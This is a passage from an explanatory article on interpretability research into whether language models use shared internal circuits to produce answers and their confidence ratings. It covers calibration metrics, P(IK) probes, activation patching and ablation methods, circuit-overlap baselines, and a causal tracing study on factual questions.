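# Whether language models use the same internal circuits to answer a question and to express confidence in the answer

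## Answers, confidence and circuits in a language model

A user asks a language model for the common name of *Sciurus carolinensis*. The model writes "Eastern gray squirrel" and, when the user asks how sure it is, writes "90%". The circuits that retrieved the name may also produce the confidence figure, or another part of the network may assess the answer and supply the figure.

Researchers frame this question in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that causally produces a given behaviour. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which is also the source of the squirrel question, gave the name "shared circuits hypothesis" to the idea that the circuits that answer a question also carry the model's uncertainty about it. This matters to anyone who relies on confidence scores, because a score that depends on the same faulty recall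 as the answer may mislead when the answer is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and inspect. These models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the experiments mostly use short factual questions. It is still unclear how far the findings apply to larger models and longer tasks.

### Inside the network

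A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split the same text differently. In examples from Teplica and colleagues, Google's Gemma 2 9B splits the name "Abdullah Ahmad Badawi" into four tokens, while Meta's Llama 2 7B splits it into nine. At each step, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding procedure picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This design is called a decoder-only transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the standard design behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its recent models.

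Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a numerical representation of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all the layers exchange information. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so different layers can write to different parts of it without interfering. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. Traces of how a retrieval went could therefore remain in the stream for a later component to read.

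Two kinds of layer do the reading and writing. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and a head moves information between positions: it reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to the stream of another. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) works on a single position at a time and transforms what it finds there. One block of the network contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, so the state after block *l* is

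state after block *l* = state after block *l* − 1 + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer.

After the last block, a final matrix converts the state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The causal mask lets an attention head attend only to its own position and earlier ones, which limits the information available for computing confidence at each point in the text. The answer-start position is the last prompt token before the answer. Its state determines the first answer token and cannot depend on anything the model writes afterwards. The post-answer position is the token immediately after the answer, usually a newline. It has access to the whole question and answer, but not to any request for a rating that comes later. The rating position is the last token before the model states its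 confidence, and it has access to the question, the answer and the request. A network could in principle compute its confidence at any of these positions.

### Three measures of confidence

The word "confidence" covers three quantities in this literature, and a result about one of them need not hold for another.

Token log-probability is the most direct. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it, and researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

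log p(answer | question) = Σₜ log p(token *t* | question, earlier answer tokens).

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.684, the product of the three, and a natural log-probability of about −0.38. Longer answers multiply more probabilities, so they tend to score lower regardless of their quality. For this reason, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged the score over the tokens when they tested how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

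A second kind of confidence comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The probe takes a vector of activations from the residual stream and returns an estimate, such as the probability that the model's answer is correct. The probe is not part of the model and does not affect its output.

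Verbal confidence is the number or phrase a model produces when someone asks how sure it is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) explain in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that it is popular because most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities or activations, so users often have to ask for a confidence estimate.

These measures can disagree, partly because token probability depends on how an answer is worded. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer in two forms. If a model gives the first form a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.4, either number alone makes the model look unsure, although it has put 0.9 on the shared answer. Teplica and colleagues add that for chat models, which developers train further after the initial training on text, token probabilities no longer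 correspond to an underlying distribution over possible strings.

A probe's output can differ from the model's text for another reason. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, using the correct answers, and it may pick up a pattern in the activations that has no influence on what the model writes. The model generates its verbal rating, such as "90%", by the same next-token procedure that produced "squirrel", and nothing in that procedure forces the rating to match the probability of an earlier token.

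Liang and colleagues illustrate one such split with a mathematics question for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model from Alibaba. Its sampled answers were wrong but agreed with one another, so the model looked certain. Its internal state, however, lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. The method in *U-Space* (2026) assumes such a gap and divides uncertainty into a part that the model can put into words and a remainder that it may never report. Only experiments can establish whether a given network works that way. Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between first-order confidence, which comes straight from the signal that selected the answer, and second-order confidence, which comes from a partly independent evaluation of the answer.

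### Calibration and discrimination

One way a confidence score can be good is by being well calibrated, which means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, about 70% of the answers rated 70% should be correct. Researchers measure miscalibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

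Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5.

If a model answers ten questions, rates every answer 90% and gets six right, all ten answers fall into one bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE is 0.30. The 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are all tied, and each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5. If the model instead rates every answer 60%, ECE drops to a perfect 0 because average confidence matches accuracy, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because the ratings still can't be used to pick out the four wrong answers. A model can also have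 a perfect AUROC and a poor ECE. If it rates its six right answers 95% and its four wrong ones 90%, AUROC is 1, but with one bin for each rating, ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39.

For the question of mechanism, discrimination is usually more informative than calibration. Someone who knows a model's average accuracy can repair its calibration without changing its weights. Kadavath and colleagues did something close to this with a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer. The model's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment to the temperature, the setting that flattens or sharpens the output distribution, largely corrected them on three evaluations. A high AUROC is harder to achieve because the confidence score has to vary with something about the individual question or answer. Real models tend to fall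 between the extremes. Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for the verbal confidence of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models.

### The P(IK) probe

Much of the research on shared circuits depends on P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", a measure that Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. P(IK) is the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has written any answer.

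The team took questions from TriviaQA, a large public collection of trivia, and had the model answer each one 30 times at temperature 1, which samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If 20 answers were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an extra output, called a value head, to the network and trained it to predict the label from the final token of the question. They also tried training the model to state its confidence in text as a percentage, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they continued with the value head.

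The training adjusted the whole model along with the new output, whereas a probe in today's sense reads from a fixed network. A good score therefore showed that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the original network already held the prediction in a readable form.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions, and its predictions there were well calibrated. Performance was worse on new kinds of task. The table gives AUROC for the value head after training on trivia alone, and after training on every task listed except GSM8K.

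| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA (a missing word in a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The trivia-trained value head transferred well to arithmetic, perhaps because longer sums are visibly harder. On LAMBADA it did little better than chance and was very poorly calibrated, because it gave low values to nearly every question. Training on more kinds of task helped throughout, even on GSM8K, which was in neither training set. The need for this broader training suggests that much of what the value head had learned was specific to trivia.

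To test whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for anyone, the team compared two models with 12 billion parameters, the same architecture and different training text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the models got right. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the questions that only A could answer and 0.408 to those that only B could answer. Model B averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The score therefore reflects some self-knowledge, but the difference is only about six percentage points on the questions where it should be clearest. In a second test, each model was trained to predict its own record of success and the other model's. Starting from B worked better than starting from A for predicting B's record (AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the starting model made no difference for predicting A's. General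 question difficulty could account for a large part of what P(IK) captures.

The score depended on more than the wording of the question. When the 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%, although the training had included no source documents of this kind.

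Later researchers predicted the same target without retraining the language model. Teplica and colleagues sample 32 answers per question, record the last-layer activations at the end of the question, and fit a logistic classifier to them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses the label P(IK) slightly differently, to mean the share of 20 sampled answers that are correct, calculated without a classifier.

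### Four ways to study a mechanism

Probing tests whether a model's activations contain information about a given property. Researchers run the model on many examples, save the activations at a chosen layer and position, and train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* does this with 7,227 trivia questions and four token positions, and scores each example with a probe that had not seen it in training. A successful probe shows that the property can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method, since researchers train the probe and the model in separate steps. A probe may therefore predict errors very well from a signal that never influences the confidence the model states, such as "90%". Probe accuracy also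 needs a baseline, because a probe can do respectably on a network with random weights, and a flexible one can memorise its training examples. Careful studies compare the probe's performance with that of one trained on scrambled labels.

Activation patching changes a model's activations rather than only reading them. The researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another and observes the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example in which the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to cause the change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the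 direction of copying matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. Many papers on factual recall use the first method under the name causal tracing.

Patching reveals only components that handle the difference between the two prompts, so it misses any that treat both landmarks alike, such as one that registers that the answer should be a city. A successful patch late in the network does not show that the patched component did the computation, because its activation already reflects everything the earlier layers computed in the healthy run. Negative results can also mislead, because when a behaviour needs two inputs at once, restoring either alone has no effect. Teplica and colleagues saw this with "Google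 Street View", where restoring any single token of the name had little effect. The findings may also not hold for kinds of prompt the researchers did not use.

Ablation removes a component to measure what the model loses. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, its average over many examples, or its value from another run. If the behaviour suffers, the component was necessary for it, at least under those conditions. But Teplica and colleagues note that zeroing an early or late MLP layer sometimes leaves a model unable to write coherent language, in which case a fall in accuracy reveals little about the question at hand. For the same reason, an ablation that harms both the answer and the confidence is weak evidence by itself that the two share a circuit. Ablation can also make an important head look minor, because some models contain backup heads that become active when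 another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. To build a confidence vector, researchers compare activations from high-confidence and low-confidence examples and extract the direction along which they differ. They then add the vector at various strengths while the model is working on a new question. If the stated confidence rises and falls with the strength of the vector, the vector can control it. However, the model need not use that direction when there is no steering, and a strong enough vector can produce activations that never occur with ordinary text. The vector may also represent something other than confidence. A direction extracted from hesitant and assured answers could simply encode words like "maybe" and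 "probably", which is why Kumaran and colleagues first had another model, GPT-4o-mini, confirm that none of the answers in their data contained such language.

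## What it would mean for an answer and its confidence to share a circuit

An answer and a confidence rating can overlap inside a network in at least four ways. They may depend on the same components, arise at the same token position and layer, carry the same signal, or lie along the same direction in activation space. Any one of these can hold without the others, so a finding of "shared circuits" means little unless we know which kind of overlap the researchers measured.

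### Four senses of "shared"

Two outputs share a component when the same attention head or MLP layer causally contributes to both. This is a weak form of sharing, because the network applies the same weights at every token position. When a model answers "Eastern gray squirrel" and rates its confidence at 90, the MLP layer in block 20 may help to select "Eastern" at the answer-start position and "90" at the rating position. Its input is different each time, and the two computations may have nothing in common except the weights. This caveat applies to the shared circuits hypothesis of Teplica and colleagues, which concerns components.

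One component can also write two independent signals in a single step. Suppose an MLP layer adds the vector

a·**u** + c·**v**

to the residual stream, where **u** and **v** are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The number *a* depends on which animal the question names, and *c* on how familiar the name is from training. A later component that reads along **u** takes the dot product of the vector with **u** and gets *a*, whatever the value of *c*, because the dot product of **u** and **v** is zero. Another component can read *c* in the same way. The two signals come from the same layer, at the same position and moment, and still vary independently.

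Outputs can share a position without sharing components. Two heads in the same layer can write to the last token of the question, one adding the animal's name and the other an estimate of its familiarity. The same components can also produce different outputs at different positions. Kumaran and colleagues could change a model's stated confidence by steering at the post-answer position but not at the answer-start position. This suggests a separation by position, but the model could still be using the same heads and MLP layers at both.

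A signal is a quantity that varies from question to question, such as the margin by which the best candidate beats the runner-up. Suppose this margin is present at the answer-start position, and a later head copies it to the rating position along a new direction. The rating and the answer then share a signal, even though the position and direction differ and the copying head played no part in choosing the answer. This kind of sharing matters most to someone who relies on the rating, because if confidence is a copy of the answer's margin, it will be high whenever a wrong answer wins easily.

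Directions can coincide for trivial reasons. The matrix that turns the final state into logits is the same at every position, so the same direction raises the token "90" whether the model is multiplying 9 by 10 or rating an answer, even though the two tasks use no common signal. Different directions don't guarantee independence either, since two orthogonal directions can carry copies of one signal.

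### Three possible designs

The simplest design is a direct readout, in which the network converts the strength of the winning answer into a confidence rating. Alternatively, shared components could retrieve the fact and produce two outputs, one for the answer and one for the confidence. In a third design, a separate circuit takes the finished answer as input and estimates how well it fits the question.

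There is some evidence that people use the same systems to make a decision and to judge their confidence in it. In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) reviewed research on confidence and on how people detect their own errors. They concluded that both rely on processing that continues after the decision, within the systems that made it.

The designs make different predictions about what happens when a researcher intervenes.

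| Intervention | Direct readout | Common machinery, separate outputs | Separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the answer signal but keep the written answer | Rating falls | Rating changes only if the damage reaches the confidence output | Rating stays the same |
| Ablate the components that form the confidence estimate | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy survives |
| Steer along the confidence direction | Preference for the answer shifts along with the rating | Only the rating changes | Only the rating changes |
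| Replace the written answer with a worse one | Rating still reflects the original winner | Depends on whether the confidence output comes before or after the answer | Rating falls |

Steering can provide evidence against a direct readout, but it can't distinguish between the other two designs. Ablation is more useful there, provided that it targets the right components. Every design needs some components that turn an internal estimate into a token such as "90". Ablating those would disrupt the rating but not the answer under all three designs, so the result wouldn't help tell them apart. A real network may also mix the designs, in which case the effects will be partial.

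### First-order and second-order confidence

Decision neuroscience has an exact model of the direct readout. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person who has to judge whether something is moving left or right. The true direction *d* is −1 for left and +1 for right. The person has one piece of internal evidence, X_act, which equals *d* plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², and answers "right" whenever X_act is above zero. In a first-order model, the same number determines confidence. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

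P(right | X_act = x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x/σ²)).

This is above 0.5 whenever *x* is positive, which is exactly when the person answers "right". When *x* is negative, the person answers "left", and confidence in "left" is again above 0.5. Suppose the movement is to the left but noise makes *x* equal to 0.05, with σ = 1. The person wrongly answers "right" with a confidence of 0.525. A first-order system's confidence can be this low, but it can never fall below 0.5, because the other answer would then be more likely and the system would have given that answer instead.

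*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* applies the argument to language models, using token log-probability as X_act. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes its most probable token, so no other token has higher confidence by this measure. A purely first-order system would therefore have no basis for deciding that it had made an error.

The argument holds strictly only when there are two possible answers of one token each. With many candidates, the most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.3, and a first-order system could then rate that answer as probably wrong, though it could not rate any particular alternative as better. Answers of several tokens are another exception. Suppose the first token of answer A has a probability of 0.6 and the rest 0.5, while the first token of answer B has 0.4 and the rest 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A's first token, although A has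 a total probability of 0.30 and B has 0.36. A system that compared whole answers could rank B higher afterwards without any new source of evidence.

Fleming and Daw's second-order model adds a confidence signal, X_conf, separate from the signal that produces the answer. Both signals vary around the truth, each with its own level of noise. The correlation between their noise, ρ, can vary, so the answer and confidence can share a signal to different degrees. To rate an answer, the person combines X_conf with the answer itself and an estimate of how reliable such answers are, much as one would judge somebody else's answer. If X_conf strongly favors the other answer, confidence drops below 0.5 and the person detects the error. In simulations with accuracy held at about 84%, error detection was best when X_conf had little noise. It disappeared as ρ approached 1 and the model reverted to a first-order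 one, in which the same signal determines both the answer and confidence.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* compares the two signals in a language model to recall and recognition. A person asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" and then, on seeing it written down, recognise that it is wrong. A language model could make a similar check at the post-answer position, where the finished answer is available. If the model learnt the wrong capital in training, recognition is likely to fail along with recall.

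Second-order confidence need not come from a separate circuit. Fleming and Daw leave open whether the confidence signal, X_conf, arises in a parallel pathway, from the same neural activity at a later time, or as a noisy copy of the decision signal, X_act. Evidence of second-order confidence counts against a direct readout but is compatible with either a shared circuit or a separate evaluator.

Error detection alone does not prove that confidence is second-order either. Fleming and Daw also describe a "postdecisional" model, in which evidence keeps adding to a single total after the person answers. If a person answers "right" at *x* = 0.3 and then receives further evidence of −1.1, the total becomes −0.8 and, with σ = 1, confidence in "right" falls to 17%. The person has detected a possible error using only one running total. Later layers and positions in a language model could add to an estimate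 similarly.

Unlike other models, the second-order model holds that people use their own answers as evidence about what they perceived, so their confidence ratings should be more informative after a decision than before it. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* tested this in two experiments with people. In both, ratings separated right from wrong decisions more efficiently when people had information about their own action. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after a decision, but this appeared in only one of the experiments.

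### A model that knows only its record

These definitions are harder to apply to a model that stores, apart from its facts, how often it is right on each topic. Suppose it answers 100 geography questions, gets 90 right and rates every answer 90%. It then answers 100 chemistry questions, gets 60 right and rates every answer 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and it also discriminates reasonably well. Of the 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher rating in 3,600 and the two tie in 3,300. With ties counted as half, AUROC is (3,600 + 1,650)/7,500 = 0.70, about the same as for Gemma 3 27B's verbal confidence in the tests by Kumaran and colleagues.

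An AUROC of about 0.7 is therefore possible even when confidence has no connection with the recall of any particular fact, though this doesn't mean that Gemma works from a record of topics. If a researcher disrupted the retrieval of one city's name in a model that did, and the model answered with another city, its stated confidence would still be 90%. The answer and the rating would share only the components that process the question and identify its topic.

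The imagined model has no direct readout, because its rating does not depend on the strength of the answer signal. It has no separate evaluator of the answer either, because the rating would stay at 90% if someone replaced the correct city with an absurd one. It most closely resembles a limiting case of Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which there is no evidence about the individual answer. In one of their simulations, the evidence used to judge confidence (X_conf) was exactly neutral, but confidence was still about 0.7 because the calculation included the average reliability of the system's answers. The imagined model's rating likewise depends only on its record on the topic.

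Evidence that confidence is independent of recall is therefore no evidence that the model checks its answers. Researchers can detect a topic record by comparing questions within one topic, where this model's AUROC is exactly 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of P(IK) in two models suggested that the problem arises in practice.

### Baseline overlap

Suppose researchers identify 100 components that matter for answering and 100 that matter for confidence, and find that 50 are on both lists. Whether that is a large overlap depends on how many components two unrelated circuits would share. For random draws of n₁ and n₂ components from a pool of N,

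expected overlap = n₁ × n₂ / N.

Suppose a network has 1,000 components, and the answer circuit and the confidence circuit each contain 100 of them and share 50. If both circuits could draw on the whole network, chance would produce an expected overlap of 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10, and 50 would be strong evidence of a shared mechanism. But 200 of the components may matter to all fluent output, because they process grammar or combine word fragments, and both circuits may come from those 200. The expected overlap is then 100 × 100 / 200 = 50, so the observed overlap is no evidence that the circuits share anything specific to answering or expressing confidence.

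A significance test against the whole network would correctly reject chance as the explanation for an overlap of 50 components, but a pool of general-purpose components would produce the same result. For random draws from 1,000 components, the standard deviation of the overlap is about 2.8, so 50 is 14 standard deviations above the expected value.

Researchers often express overlap as a Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. In the example, 10 shared components give an index of 10/190, or 0.05, and 50 give 50/150, or 0.33.

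### Evidence on reuse across tasks

Language models reuse components for different tasks, sometimes because the tasks need the same procedure. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model. In one, the model completes a short text about Matthew and Robert that breaks off as Robert gives a ring to somebody, and the correct next word is "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of three coloured objects and states the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to select an item from earlier in the text and copy it. Of the 32 most important attention heads, 25 (78%) served both tasks.

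The team also compared these circuits with those for less similar tasks. A circuit for choosing a plausible end year for an event had 18 components and shared three (17%) with the name circuit and four (22%) with the colour circuit. A circuit for recalling capital cities had 16 components and shared four (25%) with each of those two. The 78% overlap is far above this rough baseline.

An intervention gave better evidence that the two tasks share a procedure. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, partly because some heads that suppress wrong names in the other task were not suppressing wrong colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The gain alone is not very surprising, because the researchers used the correct answers to direct the attention. The effect on the heads that copy the final answer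 is more telling, because they then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

Two circuits with low overlap may still follow the same procedure, because larger networks have more heads that can do a given job. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads were the same for both tasks. In the larger GPT-2 XL none were, yet many of its important heads had the same copying function.

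Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested more directly whether overlap shows that two tasks use the same mechanism. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs its task when researchers corrupt everything outside the circuit. The team scored this as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where *m* is performance with only the circuit intact, *b* is the whole model's normal performance and *b′* is its performance on corrupted input. Their cross-task test runs the circuit for one task on another. If two tasks share a mechanism, each circuit should work for both.

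In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for every pair of tasks had a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25 for components, however different the tasks were. Overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 across all pairs, but it was an unreliable predictor in the middle of the range. For example, the circuit for naming the country of a capital city and the circuit for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had an index of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap figure can't show this asymmetry. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the category circuit did better because it was much larger.

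The overlap between unrelated tasks can be even higher. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right name and answering school science questions. The figures below come from a later revision of the paper, which covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The first version, from May 2026, covered seven models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of components with the most influence on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples.

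They then measured consistency and specificity. Consistency is the share of an individual example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more performance on a task drops when researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate those of the other five tasks. They estimated the effect of patching with two fast methods, EAP-IG (from Hanna and colleagues) and relevance patching. They repeated the analysis with individual neurons, the units inside an MLP layer.

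| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median) | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap in accuracy | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap in accuracy | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Ablating another task's circuit of heads and MLP layers damaged performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. With EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Such layers plausibly do general work that any task needs. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna,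 Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) likewise found signs of a common set of mechanisms across tasks that concern the form of language.

Li and Subramani criticise earlier work, including that of Merullo and colleagues, for not separating a shared procedure from components that every task needs. This is only partly fair to Merullo and colleagues, who used comparison tasks and an intervention, and left the MLP layers that dominate the common core out of their main comparison. But it applies fully to any study that reports only the overlap between answering and confidence. With EAP-IG, an overlap index of about 0.5 between answering and confidence would be no higher than the index between addition and school science.

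The measured overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. EAP-IG and relevance patching, applied to the same task in the same model, produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.23, well below the 0.56 for different tasks under EAP-IG alone. Some components are specific to a task. Ablating the components that belonged to addition and not to the task paired with it removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. None of the six tasks involved a confidence rating, so it is unknown whether confidence would resemble addition or the other tasks in this respect.

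### What a convincing test needs

To show that answers and confidence share components, researchers have to intervene on both circuits. They should ablate the answer circuit and measure the confidence ratings, then ablate the confidence circuit and measure accuracy. They should also keep each circuit intact while corrupting everything else, and test whether that circuit supports the other output, as in the cross-task test of Hanna and colleagues. Before any of this, they need to check the circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six circuits from the literature preserved the model's behaviour, localised it and contained no unnecessary components. Circuits discovered in trained models met these criteria to varying degrees.

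The effect of damaging a circuit should be compared with the effect of equal damage elsewhere in the model. Li and Subramani ablated random sets with the same number of heads and MLP layers as the circuit, which controls for the general loss of capacity. Measuring the baseline overlap also requires a third task, ideally one that ends in the same kind of output as a confidence rating. For example, the model could read the same question and answer and then report the number of words in the question. A component that matters equally for confidence and for word counts probably helps to produce numbers in general.

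To test for a shared circuit, researchers have to keep the written answer the same while they disrupt the components that produced it. Otherwise, an ablation may turn "Eastern gray squirrel" into nonsense, and a separate confidence circuit would correctly give the nonsense a low rating. Confidence and accuracy would then fall together even though the two share no circuit. If the prompt supplies the original answer in every run, a fall in confidence is much better evidence that the rating depends on the disrupted components.

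Showing that a signal is shared requires a finer intervention, because an activation near the answer contains information about the answer's content as well as any confidence. Kumaran and colleagues copy activations between unrelated questions. Copying from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one should lower the confidence rating, while copying between two high-confidence questions should have much less effect. The same design can test for a shared answer signal if researchers choose the donor questions by the margin of the winning answer. The questions should also come from one topic and be similarly difficult, because a record of past accuracy could otherwise produce the same pattern.

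## The test of the shared circuits hypothesis on factual questions

Teplica and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They damaged and repaired eight language models while the models answered factual questions, and recorded how each intervention changed the answer and an estimate of the model's confidence. If the same parts of a network produce both, an intervention that harms one should harm the other to a similar degree.

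The shared circuits hypothesis is that a language model can express uncertainty through the same circuits that answer the question. The alternative is that separate circuits handle uncertainty, either by cleaning up rough signals from the answering circuits or by doing their own calculation.

### Models, questions and probe

Six of the models came from Meta: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version, and Llama 3 with 8 billion, in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The other two were instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The eight models have between 26 and 42 layers.

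Of the five datasets, TriviaQA and WebQuestions contain short questions with open answers. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and ARC contains multiple-choice questions from standardised science tests. The team split ARC into two parts, one from a test called Mercury and one from 20 other tests. They used CounterFact, which contains simple facts about named people, places and things, only for causal tracing.

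The confidence estimate was a P(IK) probe, based on 32 sampled answers to each question. The model saw five examples of the answer format beforehand, and an answer counted as right if it contained an accepted answer anywhere in the text. The probe is a logistic classifier:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(**w**·**h** + b))).

Here **h** is the model's state after the last layer at the last token of the question, and training sets the vector **w** and the number *b*. If a model answers a question correctly 47% of the time, the probe should return 0.47. The team used between 2,048 and 8,192 questions for each probe and held out 20% of them for testing.

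The automatic grading was mostly reliable. In manual checks of 100 answers from each dataset, it was right 98 times on TriviaQA and 86 times on WebQuestions, where most of its errors were rejections of good answers in an unexpected format. The probes were of mixed quality. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones, ranged from 0.69 to 0.78 on TriviaQA but only from 0.50 (chance) to 0.70 on ARC.

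### Following one fact through the network

Causal tracing needs three kinds of run. In the clean run, the model normally processes a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" In the corrupted run, the researchers replace the initial vectors of the name's tokens with zeros, so the model still receives a question about somebody's religion but without the name. In a restored run, they keep the zeros but copy one activation back from the clean run, at one layer and one token position. They repeat this for many locations.

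In every run the team records *m*, the probability the model gives to the correct first token of the answer, and *p*, the output of the probe. The first token is a reasonable stand-in for the whole answer, since grading by it was right in 98 of 100 cases the team checked by hand. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also finds that when a model has to answer from memory, its uncertainty peaks at the first answer token.

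If answer and confidence share circuits, a restoration that brings back half of the lost confidence should also bring back half of the lost answer probability. The team wrote this as

(m̂ − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted),

where m̂ is the predicted answer probability in the restored run. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, while the probe returns 0.9 and 0.3. A restoration that brings the probe to 0.6 has recovered 0.3 of the lost 0.6, or half. The prediction is therefore that the answer probability recovers half of its lost 0.7, which gives m̂ = 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45.

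The formula has no adjustable numbers, so nothing in it can be tuned to fit the results. The measure of fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(m − m̂)² / Σ(m − m̄)²,

with the sums running over all restored locations and m̄ the average of the measured values. A perfect prediction gives 1. A prediction no better than always guessing the average gives 0, and a worse one gives a negative number.

The team traced 100 CounterFact questions in all eight models and excluded cases where the correct token had a clean probability of 0.05 or less. This left 414 of the 800 model-question pairs. R² was above 0.6 in most of them, but below −1 in some. For the question about Badawi, the locations that restored the answer were almost identical to those that restored the probe's confidence. They formed the two clusters found in earlier research on factual recall, one in the early layers at the tokens of the name and one in later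 layers at the last token of the question.

### The permutation test

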